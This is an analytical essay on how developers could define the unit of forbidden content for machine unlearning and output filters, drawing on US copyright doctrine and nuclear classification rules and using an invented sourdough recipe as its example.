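# Defining what to remove: the unit of forbidden content in machine unlearning and output filtering

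## Why a ban on content needs a unit

Machine unlearning and output filtering are two ways to keep a language model from giving users certain content. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, that content. An output filter leaves the model unchanged and screens its answers before the user sees them. Developers use both against private data, copyrighted text, and instructions for weapons or cyberattacks. Someone first has to decide what counts as the content: a particular text, anything that means the same, the facts in it, or the ability to work those facts out. The unit of forbidden content is the rule that settles this.

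Asking a model to "forget" something does not settle what it should withhold. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how loosely researchers use the word "unlearning", describe a developer who wants a model to forget how to help with bomb-making. Should the model withhold only step-by-step instructions, or also the broader chemistry behind them? Harmless requests are ambiguous too. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, may it still state that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France? A request to forget Stephen King could cover his life, his novels, or other people's discussion of the film adaptations. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, asks whether forgetting Joe Biden extends to the color of Biden's cat.

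Researchers have not agreed on what the unit of forbidden content should be. *What Should LLMs Forget* (October 2026) treats the question as open and proposes another candidate, the link between a question and its answer. Under this proposal, a model that should forget an author's birthplace must lose its tendency to give it when asked, but can keep the rest of the training example.

### How a language model holds information

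A language model is a large network of simple computing units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called weights, which store the effects of training. In pre-training, the first stage, developers feed the model text and have it predict each next word. An algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely next time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, puts the number of examples in the billions or trillions. Developers then post-train the model on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data to shape how it responds to users.

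Training adjusts a shared set of weights, so a model trained on a thousand pages about bread contains no separate bread page. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, therefore warn against thinking of a model as a database, because nobody can find a particular item in the weights and cleanly remove it. A single fact may not have a single location either. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) cites work suggesting that different subsets of a model's weights can encode the same fact, and evidence that recall depends on how a user phrases the question. Models that have learned "A is B" can also fail to infer that B is A.

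The form of the training text also matters. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared teaching facts to small models by repeating the same sentence with teaching them through a mix of restatements, question-and-answer pairs and implications. After repetition, the models often came close to the right answer without quite giving it, and their accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking. With varied examples, the gap shrank to 3 or 4 points. A fact that appears on the web in many wordings is therefore likely to be available to a model in a flexible form that no single page accounts for.

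A model can also produce information that never appeared in its training text. If one document mentions that Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday and another mentions that Susan lives in Philadelphia, the model may generate the claim that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. Bogen and colleagues call the two documents observed information and the conclusion latent information. They add a looser category, higher-order concepts, for large combinations of both, such as knowledge of basketball or the ability to reason mathematically. They say the line between latent information and a higher-order concept is somewhat arbitrary.

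### Removal and suppression

Removal ends the influence of chosen training data on the model. The sure way to do this is to retrain the model from scratch without that data, which is often too expensive for today's largest models. Suppression only makes chosen outputs less likely, with no guarantee about what the weights still contain. Most of what researchers call unlearning in generative models is suppression, as Bogen and colleagues point out, because it costs less and can at least be aimed at latent information.

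Developers can suppress content by training the model further, for instance until it refuses certain questions, or they can leave the model unchanged and modify the system around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and other components. An output filter is another component that screens the model's answers, and an input filter screens the user's questions. Either filter may itself be a trained model with its own error rate.

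One drawback of a filter is that it has to recognize what it blocks, so a system that reliably stops pictures of Spiderman probably has to contain a good deal of information about Spiderman. Another is that the filter is separate from the model's weights, so when a developer releases a model for download, whoever runs it decides whether to add a filter.

Suppression can leave content in the model, but less obviously, a model may still be able to generate content after it has been removed. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licenses. These included no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but they did include people's own photographs, some with Mickey in them. When Bogen and colleagues prompted the model with "Mickey Mouse", it produced a recognizable likeness. They also point out that a model that has seen many phone numbers may generate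 a particular one even after a developer has deleted every document that contained it.

Some researchers want separate names for these aims. Yoon and colleagues would reserve "machine unlearning" for removal, and *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) also divides the field into two problems. The practical reply is that if the harm comes from users seeing the content, it should be enough for the model not to answer. Yoon and colleagues accept this where controlling outputs is the whole aim. Even then, the developer needs a unit to specify which answers the model should withhold.

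### Forget sets and retain sets

In practice, developers specify the unit with examples. The forget set holds the examples whose influence or content should go, and the retain set holds those that should stay. For removal, the forget set is a list of training documents. For suppression, developers often write or collect the examples after training, such as questions and answers about a topic.

Even a precise-looking list of documents depends on someone's judgment about what to include. For example, whoever compiles a forget set for Spiderman must decide whether to include photographs of children in Spiderman costumes at Halloween. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) distinguishes the "real" forget set, which contains verbatim samples from the training data, from an "ideal" one, which also includes every other text with the same information. Nobody can collect the full ideal set, so developers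 generate a substitute for it.

The retain set is harder still, because it ought to contain everything else the model can do. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, argue that the retain set in effect determines what the forget set means. They trained models to forget the 1986 Challenger disaster while keeping other facts about the shuttle, such as the year of its first flight. They also asked which letter is the first to repeat in the word "Challenger". The original model answered correctly. After training on an older dataset, in which the word appeared only in the forget set, five of the six unlearned models gave a wrong answer or gibberish. Nobody intended to ban the word, but the dataset had no examples that trained the models to preserve it.

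### A forbidden bread recipe

Real hazardous procedures make poor teaching examples, since an explanation would have to print them. An invented sourdough recipe can take their place. Suppose that a developer must keep users from getting this bread:

> Mix 500 g of strong wheat flour, 350 g of water, 50 g of ripe sourdough starter and 10 g of salt. Fold the dough twice during the first hour. Cover it and let it rest for 16 hours at 12 °C. Shape a round loaf and leave it at room temperature for 2 hours. Bake it in a lidded pot at 240 °C for 25 minutes, then remove the lid and bake for 20 minutes more.

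Any baker would guess most of this recipe, but not the 16-hour rest at 12 °C. *Mixed Culture of Yeast and Lactic Acid Bacteria for Low-Temperature Fermentation* (Liszkowska, Motyl and colleagues, 2024) reports that a simple wheat dough is ready for the oven in two or three hours, and that the slower two-stage method ferments the dough at 30 °C. Bakeries that want to postpone baking chill the dough to between 0 and 5 °C, and neither practice uses 12 °C. The paper also cites findings that a longer, cooler rise produces more aroma compounds, so a well-read baker would know to try one, but not the exact time and temperature. A user who already has the rest of the recipe would need only one sentence from the model to complete it.

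The developer can define the forbidden thing at four levels.

| Level | What it covers in the bread case |
|---|---|
| Exact text | The five sentences above, word for word |
| Paraphrase or translation | "Keep the covered dough at about 54 °F until sixteen hours have passed"; the whole recipe in Polish |
| Separate facts | The dough rests for 16 hours; the rest takes place at 12 °C; the water weighs 70 percent as much as the flour |
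| General ability | Planning times, temperatures and quantities for a new dough; working out why a loaf came out flat |

The exact text is observed information if the page was in the training data. Even at the second level the numbers can change, since 12 °C and 54 °F are nearly the same temperature but share no digits. At the third level the recipe doesn't have to be in one place. One web page might mention the 16 hours and another the temperature. The 70 percent appears nowhere in the recipe, but anyone can calculate it from its first sentence.

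The general ability need not come from the recipe at all. *Sourdough Bread Quality* describes how longer fermentation makes sourdough more acidic. At 30 °C, its pH falls from about 4.5 to 4.7 after 4 hours to 3.3 to 3.5 after 10. The extra acid makes the dough stretch more easily and the bread harder. A model that has learned such relations could read a complaint about a hard, sour loaf and suggest a shorter or cooler rest. If it had learned enough of them, it might work out a rest close to 16 hours at 12 °C without having trained on the recipe. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) regard this as a basic obstacle to unlearning hazardous subjects. They describe a piece of knowledge as fairly local, while a capability comes from many pieces working together, and a model may rebuild a capability that developers removed from harmless knowledge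 that they left in.

### Targets that are too narrow or too wide

An under-inclusive target misses content that the developer wanted to remove. If the developer bans only the exact text of the recipe, a user who asks for it in Fahrenheit still gets the recipe. An over-inclusive target also removes content that the developer meant to keep. If the developer bans everything to do with fermenting dough, someone who asks why a pizza base did not rise gets no help. Bogen and colleagues give a more serious example of over-inclusion. A high-school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, but a developer who removed all of high-school chemistry for that reason would almost certainly be removing too much.

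The risk of forbidding too much grows when the forbidden subject relies on the same basic knowledge as useful ones. According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), current methods work reasonably well on isolated targets, such as the biographies of made-up authors, but do much more damage to related harmless knowledge when the target has both good and bad uses.

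One target can miss forbidden content and remove permitted content at the same time, so the two errors are not always a trade-off. A filter that blocks every answer containing "16 hours" and "12 °C" lets the Fahrenheit version through and stops a forecast of 16 hours of rain at 12 °C. Both errors also appeared in trained models in the Challenger experiments. Before unlearning, the small Llama model that Peleg and colleagues used could reveal all of the target facts under one phrasing or another, and it scored 51 percent on questions about information it was meant to retain. Unlearning with GradDiff on the older dataset left 16 percent of the target facts recoverable and cut the retain score to 24 percent.

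Peleg and colleagues then kept the method but replaced the examples with a new dataset that specified in much finer detail what to forget and what to keep. GradDiff now left 4 percent of the facts recoverable, with a retain score of 45 percent. Five of the six methods they tried removed more with the new examples, so much of the methods' apparent weakness came from a poorly defined target. With the sixth method, RMU, every fact could still be recovered under some phrasing. Developers are also unlikely to define the target well at the first attempt. Barez and colleagues expect several rounds of revision as developers discover new ways in which a harmful capability can appear.

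## How copyright law separates wording from ideas and facts

Copyright gives an author the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute a work, so courts must decide which later works count as copies of it. They had to choose a unit for copying long before AI developers needed one for unlearning. A commentary in the archive Primary Sources on Copyright describes the traditional right as limited to reprinting a text. As copyright grew beyond that in the nineteenth century, judges had to work out new limits.

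US copyright law protects expression, meaning the particular way an author puts something, but not the ideas and facts expressed. This distinction addresses two problems. Protecting only the exact words would let a plagiarist escape with trivial changes, as Judge Learned Hand (1930) pointed out in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures Corporation et al*, while protecting a work against every restatement would let the first person to write about a subject own that subject.

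A copyright owner who sues must show that the copyright is valid and that the defendant copied original parts of the work. When the wording differs, the dispute is usually about substantial similarity, the degree of likeness in protected expression that infringement requires. Two works can have many similarities, none of them in protected expression, so courts need a way to decide which similarities count.

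### Methods and the books that explain them

Section 102 of GovInfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, the official text of the federal statute, separates protected works from the ideas in them. Part (a) protects original works fixed in a lasting form, such as print or a computer file. Part (b) denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", whatever form the work describes it in. The congressional report printed with the section counts instructional works, catalogs and directories as "literary works" and requires no literary merit. Copyright can therefore protect the wording of a page of instructions without stopping anyone from following them.

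Congress enacted section 102(b) in 1976, but the rule about methods goes back at least to *Baker v. Selden*, an 1879 Supreme Court case. Charles Selden had copyrighted a book about a bookkeeping system that fitted a day's, week's or month's transactions onto one page or two facing pages. The book included blank forms with ruled lines and headings. Baker sold account books that followed much the same plan but arranged the columns differently and used different headings. Selden's side argued that nobody could use the system without drawing similar forms, so the copyright in the forms must cover the system too.

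The Court accepted that users of the system needed such forms, but it concluded that the forms therefore had to be open to the public, as the system itself was. Justice Bradley called them "necessary incidents" to the art the book taught.

Bradley's main reason was the difference between copyrights and patents. An inventor who wants exclusive rights in a method has to submit it to the Patent Office, which examines whether it is new. Nobody checks whether a method in a book is new, so an author who could own a method by describing it would get exclusive rights without the examination. Bradley gave the example of a doctor who discovers a medicine and publishes a book about it. The doctor can stop other people from printing the book, but needs a patent to stop them from making the medicine.

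The ruling also depended on how people used the forms. According to Bradley, copying Selden's illustrations into a rival textbook to explain the system would still infringe, but a bookkeeper could draw the same lines in a ledger to use the system.

### Hand's series of abstractions

*Baker* separated a book from the method it taught. *Nichols* concerned a play, which teaches no method, and the question was how much of its story a later author may take. The plaintiff had written *Abie's Irish Rose*, in which a Jewish merchant's son secretly marries an Irish Catholic woman. Both fathers object on religious grounds and cut the couple off, then make peace over their twin grandchildren at Christmas. In Universal's film *The Cohens and the Kellys*, the children of two feuding neighbors, one Jewish and one Irish, also marry in secret. The Jewish father inherits a fortune and learns that it rightly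 belongs to the Irish father. He goes to give it up, and the two men reconcile.

Hand approached such cases by describing a play in a series of patterns, each more general than the last because it leaves out more of the events. The series might start with the full dialogue, then move to a detailed plot, a sentence about two families, and finally little more than the title. Protection has to stop somewhere in the series, or the playwright would own ideas. Hand wrote that nobody had ever been able to fix that boundary, "and nobody ever can".

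Judge Learned Hand conceded that any line between ideas and their expression would seem arbitrary, but said this did not excuse a court from drawing one. He found that the play and Universal's film shared only a quarrel between a Jewish father and an Irish father, their children's marriage, the birth of grandchildren, and a reconciliation. He ruled for Universal because this outline was too general for anyone to own.

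Hand accepted that a play might infringe another by following its plot or characters closely enough. If *Twelfth Night* were under copyright, a close imitation of Sir Toby Belch could infringe, but another riotous knight who disturbed a household would not. The less an author develops a character, the less copyright protects it. The lovers in *Abie's Irish Rose* were so faintly drawn that Hand could describe them only as "loving and fertile".

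Nichols had tried to prove that the works were similar by using an elaborate chart of the characters' emotions. Both Jewish fathers, for example, showed love. Hand found the labels too general to be useful, because one father adored his son throughout and the other was briefly overcome by his daughter's distress. Almost any two family comedies would match on a list containing love, anger and anxiety. A finding of similarity therefore means little without a stated level of abstraction.

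### Facts and thin protection

Copyright protects neither facts nor ideas, but for different reasons. Justice O'Connor (1991), in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc*, based the rule for facts on originality, which the US Constitution requires for copyright. A work is original if its author created it independently and with at least a little creativity. Someone who discovers a fact has not created it, even if nobody knew it before. O'Connor gives the example of census takers, who copy population figures from the world rather than create them.

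Rural was a Kansas telephone company with a directory of about 7,700 listings. Feist wanted to publish a directory for a much wider area, and Rural was the only one of 11 telephone companies that refused to license its listings. Feist used them anyway. Its staff checked 4,935 of them and usually added a street address, but 1,309 of the 46,878 listings in Feist's directory were identical to Rural's. Four of these were fictitious entries that Rural had planted to catch copyists.

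The planted entries helped to prove that Feist had copied Rural's listings. The Supreme Court nevertheless ruled for Feist because the names, towns and telephone numbers were facts. The Court did not address whether the four invented subscribers were facts too. The number of copied listings did not matter either, although the 1,309 made up about 17 percent of Rural's directory, and a court that treated the data as Rural's property could easily have called that substantial.

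Copyright can still protect a collection of facts if the compiler selected or arranged them in an original way. O'Connor called this protection "thin" because a competitor may take all the facts as long as the new work does not reproduce the same selection and arrangement. Rural's directory did not qualify even for thin protection, because it listed every subscriber in alphabetical order, which the Court thought practically inevitable. Lawyers describe protection as "thick" for works such as novels, in which the author invents most of the content and a later work can infringe without repeating any sentence.

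Lower courts had sometimes protected compilations as a reward for the labor of collecting them, under a theory known as "sweat of the brow". This meant a second publisher had to gather the same information again. The Supreme Court rejected the theory, partly because copyright is meant to encourage people to build on published facts without wasting effort on repeating the research.

### Wording that nobody can avoid

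Copyright may not protect even the wording if an idea leaves little choice about how to express it. Courts then say that expression and idea have merged. The standard illustration is *Morrissey v. Procter & Gamble* (1967). Morrissey owned the copyright in a set of rules for a sweepstakes that used entrants' social security numbers, and complained that Procter & Gamble had copied the first rule almost exactly. Both versions, as given in a student case brief on LSD.Law, told entrants to print their name, address and social security number on a boxtop or plain paper, except that Procter & Gamble's said "Tide boxtop".

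*Copyright--Protection Denied to Verbal Expression of Simple Subject Matter* (1968), a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, reports that the appeals court ruled against Morrissey because such a simple matter could be expressed in only a limited number of ways. If copyright protected each version, a few people could register them all and nobody else could run the contest. Near-verbatim copying was lawful in this case because there were so few alternatives.

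Merger can apply even when there are a small number of ways to express an idea. Samuelson, in *Reconceptualizing Copyright's Merger Doctrine*, examined 150 court opinions and found a common mistake in them, the belief that merger applies only when there is no other way to express the idea. Samuelson also disputes the usual account that merger began with *Baker*, which was mainly about the difference between explaining a useful art and practicing it. The term came from a case in the early 1980s between Apple and Franklin. Franklin had copied Apple's operating system so that its own computers could run programs written for the Apple II. It argued that it had no choice, but it had conceded that it could have rewritten at least some of the operating system programs, and the appeals court rejected the defense.

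Under a related rule, copyright does not protect stock elements, which lawyers call *scènes à faire*, or scenes that have to be there. In a case over several works about the Hindenburg airship disaster, a court disregarded the German beer halls, greetings and songs that the works shared, because a story set in Nazi Germany would be expected to have them. Merger would not apply to a beer hall, since an author could describe one in many ways, but including one is too standard a choice to count as any author's own.

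### *Computer Associates v. Altai*, step by step

Courts had to apply these rules together to computer programs, because a program is a text that also performs a function. Walker (1992), in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.*, set out a procedure for comparing two programs that share no code. Computer Associates sold software that scheduled jobs on IBM mainframes. One component, ADAPTER, translated the scheduler's requests into the form each operating system required, so the rest of the program could run unchanged on different systems.

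Altai sold a rival scheduler and hired a programmer, Claude Arney, from Computer Associates. Arney secretly brought ADAPTER's source code with him and used it to write a similar component called OSCAR, taking about 30 percent of OSCAR's code from ADAPTER. Altai learned of the copying when Computer Associates sued in 1988. It locked Arney's copy away and had eight programmers who had never worked on OSCAR rewrite the affected parts, which took about six months. Altai accepted liability for the old version, OSCAR 3.4, and did not contest damages of $364,444. The appeal was about whether the structure of the rewritten version, OSCAR 3.5, still infringed.

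In an earlier case, *Whelan v. Jaslow*, the court treated a program's purpose as its idea and everything not necessary to that purpose as expression. The idea there was the efficient management of a dental laboratory. Since many program structures could serve that purpose, nearly all of the program's structure became protectable. The *Altai* court objected that a program has many ideas, because it consists of smaller programs, each with its own purpose. It replaced the single division with the three-step test now known as abstraction-filtration-comparison.

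**Abstraction.** The court describes the program that the defendant allegedly copied at successive levels, from the code up to its overall function. This reverses the order in which a programmer works, starting with a purpose, dividing it into tasks and writing the code last. The trial judge, Pratt, had used five levels: object code (the ones and zeros that the computer runs), source code (what the programmer writes), parameter lists (which specify the information that one part of a program passes to another), the services that the program requests from the operating system, and the general outline.

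In the filtration step, the court removes whatever copyright does not protect at each level. It first removes ideas and elements dictated by efficiency. The merger rule applies when a task has only one or two efficient solutions, even if many others are conceivable. Walker added that good programmers all look for efficient solutions, so two of them may well arrive at the same one independently, which makes the similarity weak evidence of copying.

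The court also removes program elements that external constraints dictate, as it would remove stock scenes from a novel. The opinion lists these constraints as the computer's hardware, compatibility with other programs, manufacturers' design standards, the demands of the industry that will use the program, and accepted programming practice. The court removes public domain material as well.

In the comparison step, the court considers the protected core that remains, which the opinion calls the "golden nugget". It asks whether the defendant copied any of this core and how important the copied part is to the plaintiff's program as a whole.

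For OSCAR 3.5, very little reached the last step.

| Level | What the programs shared | How the court treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Virtually no identical lines after the rewrite | No similarity |
| Parameter lists and macros (single instructions that start a series of operations) | Several similar items | Most were in the public domain or followed from the program's function; only a few were left |
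| Services requested | Overlapping lists | The operating system and the connected application dictated them |
| General outline | Similar organizational charts | Too simple and obvious to carry weight |

The few remaining lists and macros contributed too little to the program to support a finding of infringement, and Computer Associates also had not proved that they were substantially similar, so OSCAR 3.5 did not infringe. Pratt had filtered Altai's program instead of the program Altai was accused of copying, and the appeals court told future judges to start with the plaintiff's. A judge who starts with the defendant's program may give too little weight to a passage that is short but vital to the plaintiff's program. The order made no difference here, because Pratt had found almost nothing protectable in OSCAR.

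Computer Associates argued that companies would stop investing in program design if rivals could copy a program's structure. The court accepted that the argument had some force but rejected it because *Feist* had held that hard work alone does not earn a copyright. It also cited scholars who feared that broad protection would let the first company in a field stop others from using basic programming techniques.

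On rehearing, the appeals court sent Computer Associates' separate claim for theft of trade secrets back to the trial court, because OSCAR 3.5 might still contain confidential methods that Arney had brought with him. Trade secret law can protect the ideas, processes and systems that copyright leaves free. But such claims often depend on a breach of confidence, and the wrong lies in how someone obtained or used the secret. The same rewritten program could therefore comply with copyright law and still violate trade secret law, which uses a different unit.

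### The ordinary observer

For most creative works, *Altai* left in place the two-part test for similarity from *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946). The court first asks whether the defendant copied anything, and experts may help answer this. It then asks whether the defendant took so much of what pleases the work's audience that the copying was wrongful. The judge or jury answers the second question as ordinary listeners or readers would, without expert testimony.

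Hand had taken a similar view in *Nichols*. He thought a judge should rely on a spectator's overall impression of the characters, and that a court's judgment would become less reliable the deeper experts led it into the craft of playwriting. He hoped courts would exclude such experts altogether.

Relying on a lay observer works less well for software, because most people cannot read source code well enough to form an impression of it. Walker therefore let trial judges decide how much expert help they needed with programs, but kept the lay observer for music, visual art and literature. Pratt had relied on Randall Davis, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to explain how the two programs worked.

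The two approaches can lead to different results for the same pair of works. Someone who watches two films about the Hindenburg may find them very similar because both include beer halls and songs, which filtration would have removed. Dissection, however, may cause a court to overlook an original combination of standard elements by discarding them one at a time. Under *Feist*, an original selection of unprotected material can itself be protectable.

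### Do the tests decide cases?

Many of the judges who wrote these rules doubted that the rules could make outcomes predictable. Thirty years after *Nichols*, Hand still held that no principle could determine when an imitator had gone beyond copying the idea, and concluded that decisions must "inevitably be ad hoc". The *Altai* court conceded that the limits of protection for program structure are not completely clear. Several judges have compared applying copyright to programs with assembling a jigsaw puzzle whose pieces do not quite fit, a line quoted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF).

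Even a single rule, such as merger, can be unsettled. Samuelson lists eight "myths" about merger that have arisen in the case law, including that it applies only to functional works and things found in nature, and that courts must judge it as of the date the first work was created. The main copyright treatises also differ. Nimmer's treatise calls merger "an indispensable fixture", while Patry calls it "the doctrine that is not" and regards it as merely a denial that the defendant copied anything protectable.

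Patry's complaint points to a broader criticism, that judges can use the tests to justify verdicts they have already reached. Hand's series includes no rule for where expression ends and ideas begin. A judge who believes the defendant took too much can describe the shared material in detail and call it expression, while a judge who disagrees can describe it in general terms and call it an idea. *Whelan* and *Altai* both separated idea from expression, but *Whelan* placed the idea at the program's most general level and *Altai* looked for ideas at every level, which accounts for most of the difference in how much they protected. The filters also leave room for judgment. The programmer Philip Greenspun remarks that the one for "widely accepted programming practices" will give lawyers and experts plenty to argue about.

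The best defense of filtration is that it at least forces a court to give its reasons item by item. Computer Associates could see that Judge Pratt had dismissed the organizational charts as obvious, and it argued on appeal that copyright protects obvious expression. The appeals court had to respond, and explained that by "obvious" he meant that the charts followed from the program's task and owed nothing to the author's creativity. A losing party can hardly dispute an overall impression in this way. Greenspun expects that a layperson could carry out the final comparison if the expert has done the earlier steps properly.

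The reply answers only part of the criticism, since two judges could still filter the same program differently and each have good reasons. It does make it easier to see where they disagree. Researchers have proposed mathematical measures of similarity that would rely less on judgment, but courts still decide case by case, including when the alleged copy is a summary or a memorized passage from an AI model.

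### The bread recipe under copyright

The sourdough recipe is an easier case than a mainframe scheduler. Open Casebook's *Intellectual Property*, a law textbook, uses recipes to illustrate the rule that copyright does not protect processes. Neither the list of ingredients nor the steps for combining them can be copyrighted. The *Altai* opinion contrasts a recipe for scrambled eggs with the story of Humpty Dumpty, since only the recipe is meant to be followed.

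Filtration removes most of the text. Sourdough consists of flour, water, starter and salt, mixing has to come before baking, and using a lidded pot is common practice. The 16 hours at 12 °C may be the author's own discovery, but they are part of a procedure, and section 102(b) excludes procedures and discoveries, however new. Copyright protects what remains, the author's choice of words, but only thinly, because there are few ways to tell someone to bake a loaf at 240 °C for 25 minutes. If the author had added a page about learning to bake in a grandmother's cold cellar, copyright would protect that page much more strongly.

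Someone who rewrites the method in new words and in Fahrenheit therefore does not infringe copyright. A Polish translation that follows the original sentence by sentence is riskier, even though both versions produce the same bread, because a translation is an adaptation and the author controls adaptations of whatever is original in the wording. Anyone may also bake and sell the loaf, just as Baker could sell account books, or calculate that the water weighs 70 percent as much as the flour. Anyone may repeat the 16-hour rest at 12 °C too, although a well-read baker could not have guessed that detail.

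## What changes when the information itself is the danger

A developer who wants to keep people from making the sourdough loaf has to withhold the 16-hour rest at 12 °C, which copyright leaves free to everyone. A unit taken straight from copyright would therefore let through the detail that matters most. The argument for reversing copyright's priorities has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Copyright forbids copying an author's wording but leaves everyone free to use the procedures and facts in it.
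2. A dangerous text is dangerous because of its procedures and facts.
3. A rule against dangerous information must therefore keep as its target much of what copyright discards.

This description of copyright is slightly too simple. Copyright can also cover a closely imitated plot, a translation or an original selection of facts, and someone can copy any of these without repeating the author's words. But none of these extensions covers procedures, so the premise holds for instructions.

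The history of nuclear physics supports the claim that information itself can be dangerous. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes how physicists in the United States began withholding papers on nuclear fission in 1940, without government pressure. Probably the most important of these papers reported how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which indicated that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got similar measurements wrong and turned to heavy water for the rest of the war, but they never had enough of it for key experiments. Quist thinks their program might have gone quite differently if they had learned of the American result, and one sentence in any wording would have been enough to tell them.

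The conclusion also assumes that the developer wants to prevent people from using the information. If a publisher instead objects that a chatbot recites its cookbook, the wording is still the right unit. The conclusion covers only "much of" what copyright leaves unprotected, because a dangerous text also contains harmless facts.

### Whether clear wording adds danger

One objection is that wording can be dangerous, because a clear text demands less skill from its reader. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, a case about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, Warren (1979) noted that the article's author had needed enough expertise to tell relevant from irrelevant information and to ask the right questions. Someone who reads the finished article can skip that work.

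But a writer makes a text clear by leaving out false leads, putting the steps in a workable order, explaining why they matter and choosing plain words. Only the choice of words counts as wording in copyright's sense, and a good paraphrase keeps everything else. Suppose a baker rewrites every sentence of the sourdough recipe but keeps the steps and their order. If beginners do equally well with the new version, the danger did not come from the original sentences. Banning one clear version would also achieve little, since a language model can write another on request.

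The objection still shows that a list of separate facts doesn't cover everything that should be removed. Selecting and ordering the right facts can save a reader months of work, even when all of them are public. Copyright gives thin protection to an original selection, so a hazard rule may have to cover something copyright partly protects as well as material it doesn't protect, such as the facts themselves.

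Wording also matters in a few cases. A recipe in Polish is useless to someone who can neither read nor translate it. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) describes an "evocation hazard", in which a vivid account of an event sets off psychological processes that a dry account would not. That could justify a rule about how a model describes violence, but it has little bearing on facts such as baking temperatures.

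### What carries over from copyright

Hand's series of abstractions works for a recipe as well as for a play. The sourdough text can be reduced to a list of steps, then to "a loaf with a long, cool rest", and finally to "bread". At some point the description stops being useful to a person who wants to make this loaf. Hand thought nobody could fix his boundary, which depends partly on how much an author ought to own. The developer's question is more practical and could be tested by having bakers try to make the loaf from each description. A professional needs less detail than a beginner, so the developer would have to decide whose success counts.

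The filtering step from *Altai* also applies here, but the reasons for discarding an element change, so a developer has to replace most of the filters.

| What a copyright court discards | Example from the recipe | What a hazard rule should do |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures and discoveries | The 16-hour rest at 12 °C | Keep them, since they may be the main target |
| Elements dictated by efficiency | Mixing the dough before baking it | Discard them only if they are common knowledge |
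| Accepted practice | Baking in a lidded pot | Discard it |
| Public domain material | A resting time printed in a forgotten pamphlet | Discard it only if people in the field know it |

The efficiency filter is the most misleading one to borrow. A court discards an efficient solution because the programmer had little choice, but if only one method works well for a dangerous step, that method may be the most valuable secret in the text. Public domain material also needs care, because information can be public without being widely known.

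US rules on nuclear secrets include a better way to exclude common knowledge. The Code of Federal Regulations' *How is information initially determined to be RD?* requires officials to consider whether information is so widely known, or so apparent to knowledgeable observers, that classifying it would make the secrecy program less credible. By this test, flour, salt and a hot oven are clearly too well known to restrict, but the 12 °C rest probably is not.

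The comparison should cover only what remains after filtering. An answer could repeat nine tenths of the recipe and be harmless because it omits the resting step at 12 °C, while a single sentence giving the time and temperature of that step could be a complete match. It would therefore be a mistake to judge an answer by how much of the recipe it repeats. Under *Altai*, judges avoid a similar mistake by starting from the plaintiff's program.

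Merger is a useful warning sign that a developer can't give a user the text without the fact. Copyright leaves wording free to use when a fact can be stated in only a few ways, but a developer who wants to withhold that fact must block those wordings. A text filter is more effective than usual here because there are few wordings to block. "12 °C" has a limited number of equivalents, such as the Fahrenheit figure and the number written out in various languages, while advice on how to judge whether dough is ready could take any number of forms.

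### What does not carry over

A copyright case begins with an original work and its owner, but no one owns the resting time, which might appear on a hundred websites or on none. A developer has no master copy to compare with, and no owner can complain, license a use or decide that it is acceptable. The lack of an original is also a technical problem for unlearning. Bogen and colleagues point out that there is no obvious way to turn an open-ended aim, such as removing "how to synthesize a toxic molecule", into a task for an algorithm.

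Proof of copying, such as Rural's fictitious telephone listings, matters in court because an author has no claim against someone who never copied the work. Similar evidence could help a developer find out where a model learned the recipe, but knowing the source would not change how easily someone could use it to bake the bread.

For the same reason, independent creation is no defense when the information itself is dangerous. Under copyright law, two programmers who write the same code without seeing each other's work each own what they wrote. But a user can make the loaf whether the model memorized the 16-hour rest or worked it out from general knowledge of fermentation.

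The ordinary observer is a poor judge of dangerous information. A casual reader might think two recipes are nearly identical even though one says 12 °C and the other 21 °C, and might see no resemblance between a recipe and a short note in a baker's shorthand that contains all of it. Quist's *Classification of Compilations of Information* says US classification officials must instead assume that whoever receives the information is highly qualified in the field and knows all the related unclassified information.

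That assumption is sensible for foreign weapons laboratories, but a developer also has to consider beginners. Experts can do more with a hint than beginners, who may need the whole procedure and still fail. A rule designed only for experts would restrict many hints that beginners cannot use, while a rule designed only for beginners would let experts get those hints.

### Nuclear secrets that need no official decision

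Governments have restricted information itself, and the strictest US example defines the restricted unit by subject. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data. Under the 1954 Act that replaced it, the category covers all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of certain nuclear materials, and their use to produce energy. The definition applies regardless of how the data is worded or how little detail it contains.

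Congress had considered a narrower unit. As Quist recounts, the first draft, in December 1945, separated "basic scientific information", which anyone could share, from "related technical information", which the government would restrict. Separating the two proved difficult, and the final Act controlled both.

Restricted Data is "born classified", meaning that it falls under the Act from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never seen a government document. Other government information becomes classified when an official decides to classify it. In *'Born Classified'*, a newspaper column on the hydrogen bomb case, Goodale (1979) pointed out that the government's theory did not require proof that anyone had leaked the information or that an official had ever classified it. Quist adds that a private researcher could in principle produce Restricted Data and then have no right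 to possess it.

Such a broad definition needs exceptions. Current regulations supply them as presumptions, which officials take as a starting point and can depart from:

- Officials presume that detailed weapon designs are restricted and that basic physics, chemistry and engineering are open.
- They presume that details of the critical steps in producing nuclear material are restricted, while general descriptions of the same processes are open.
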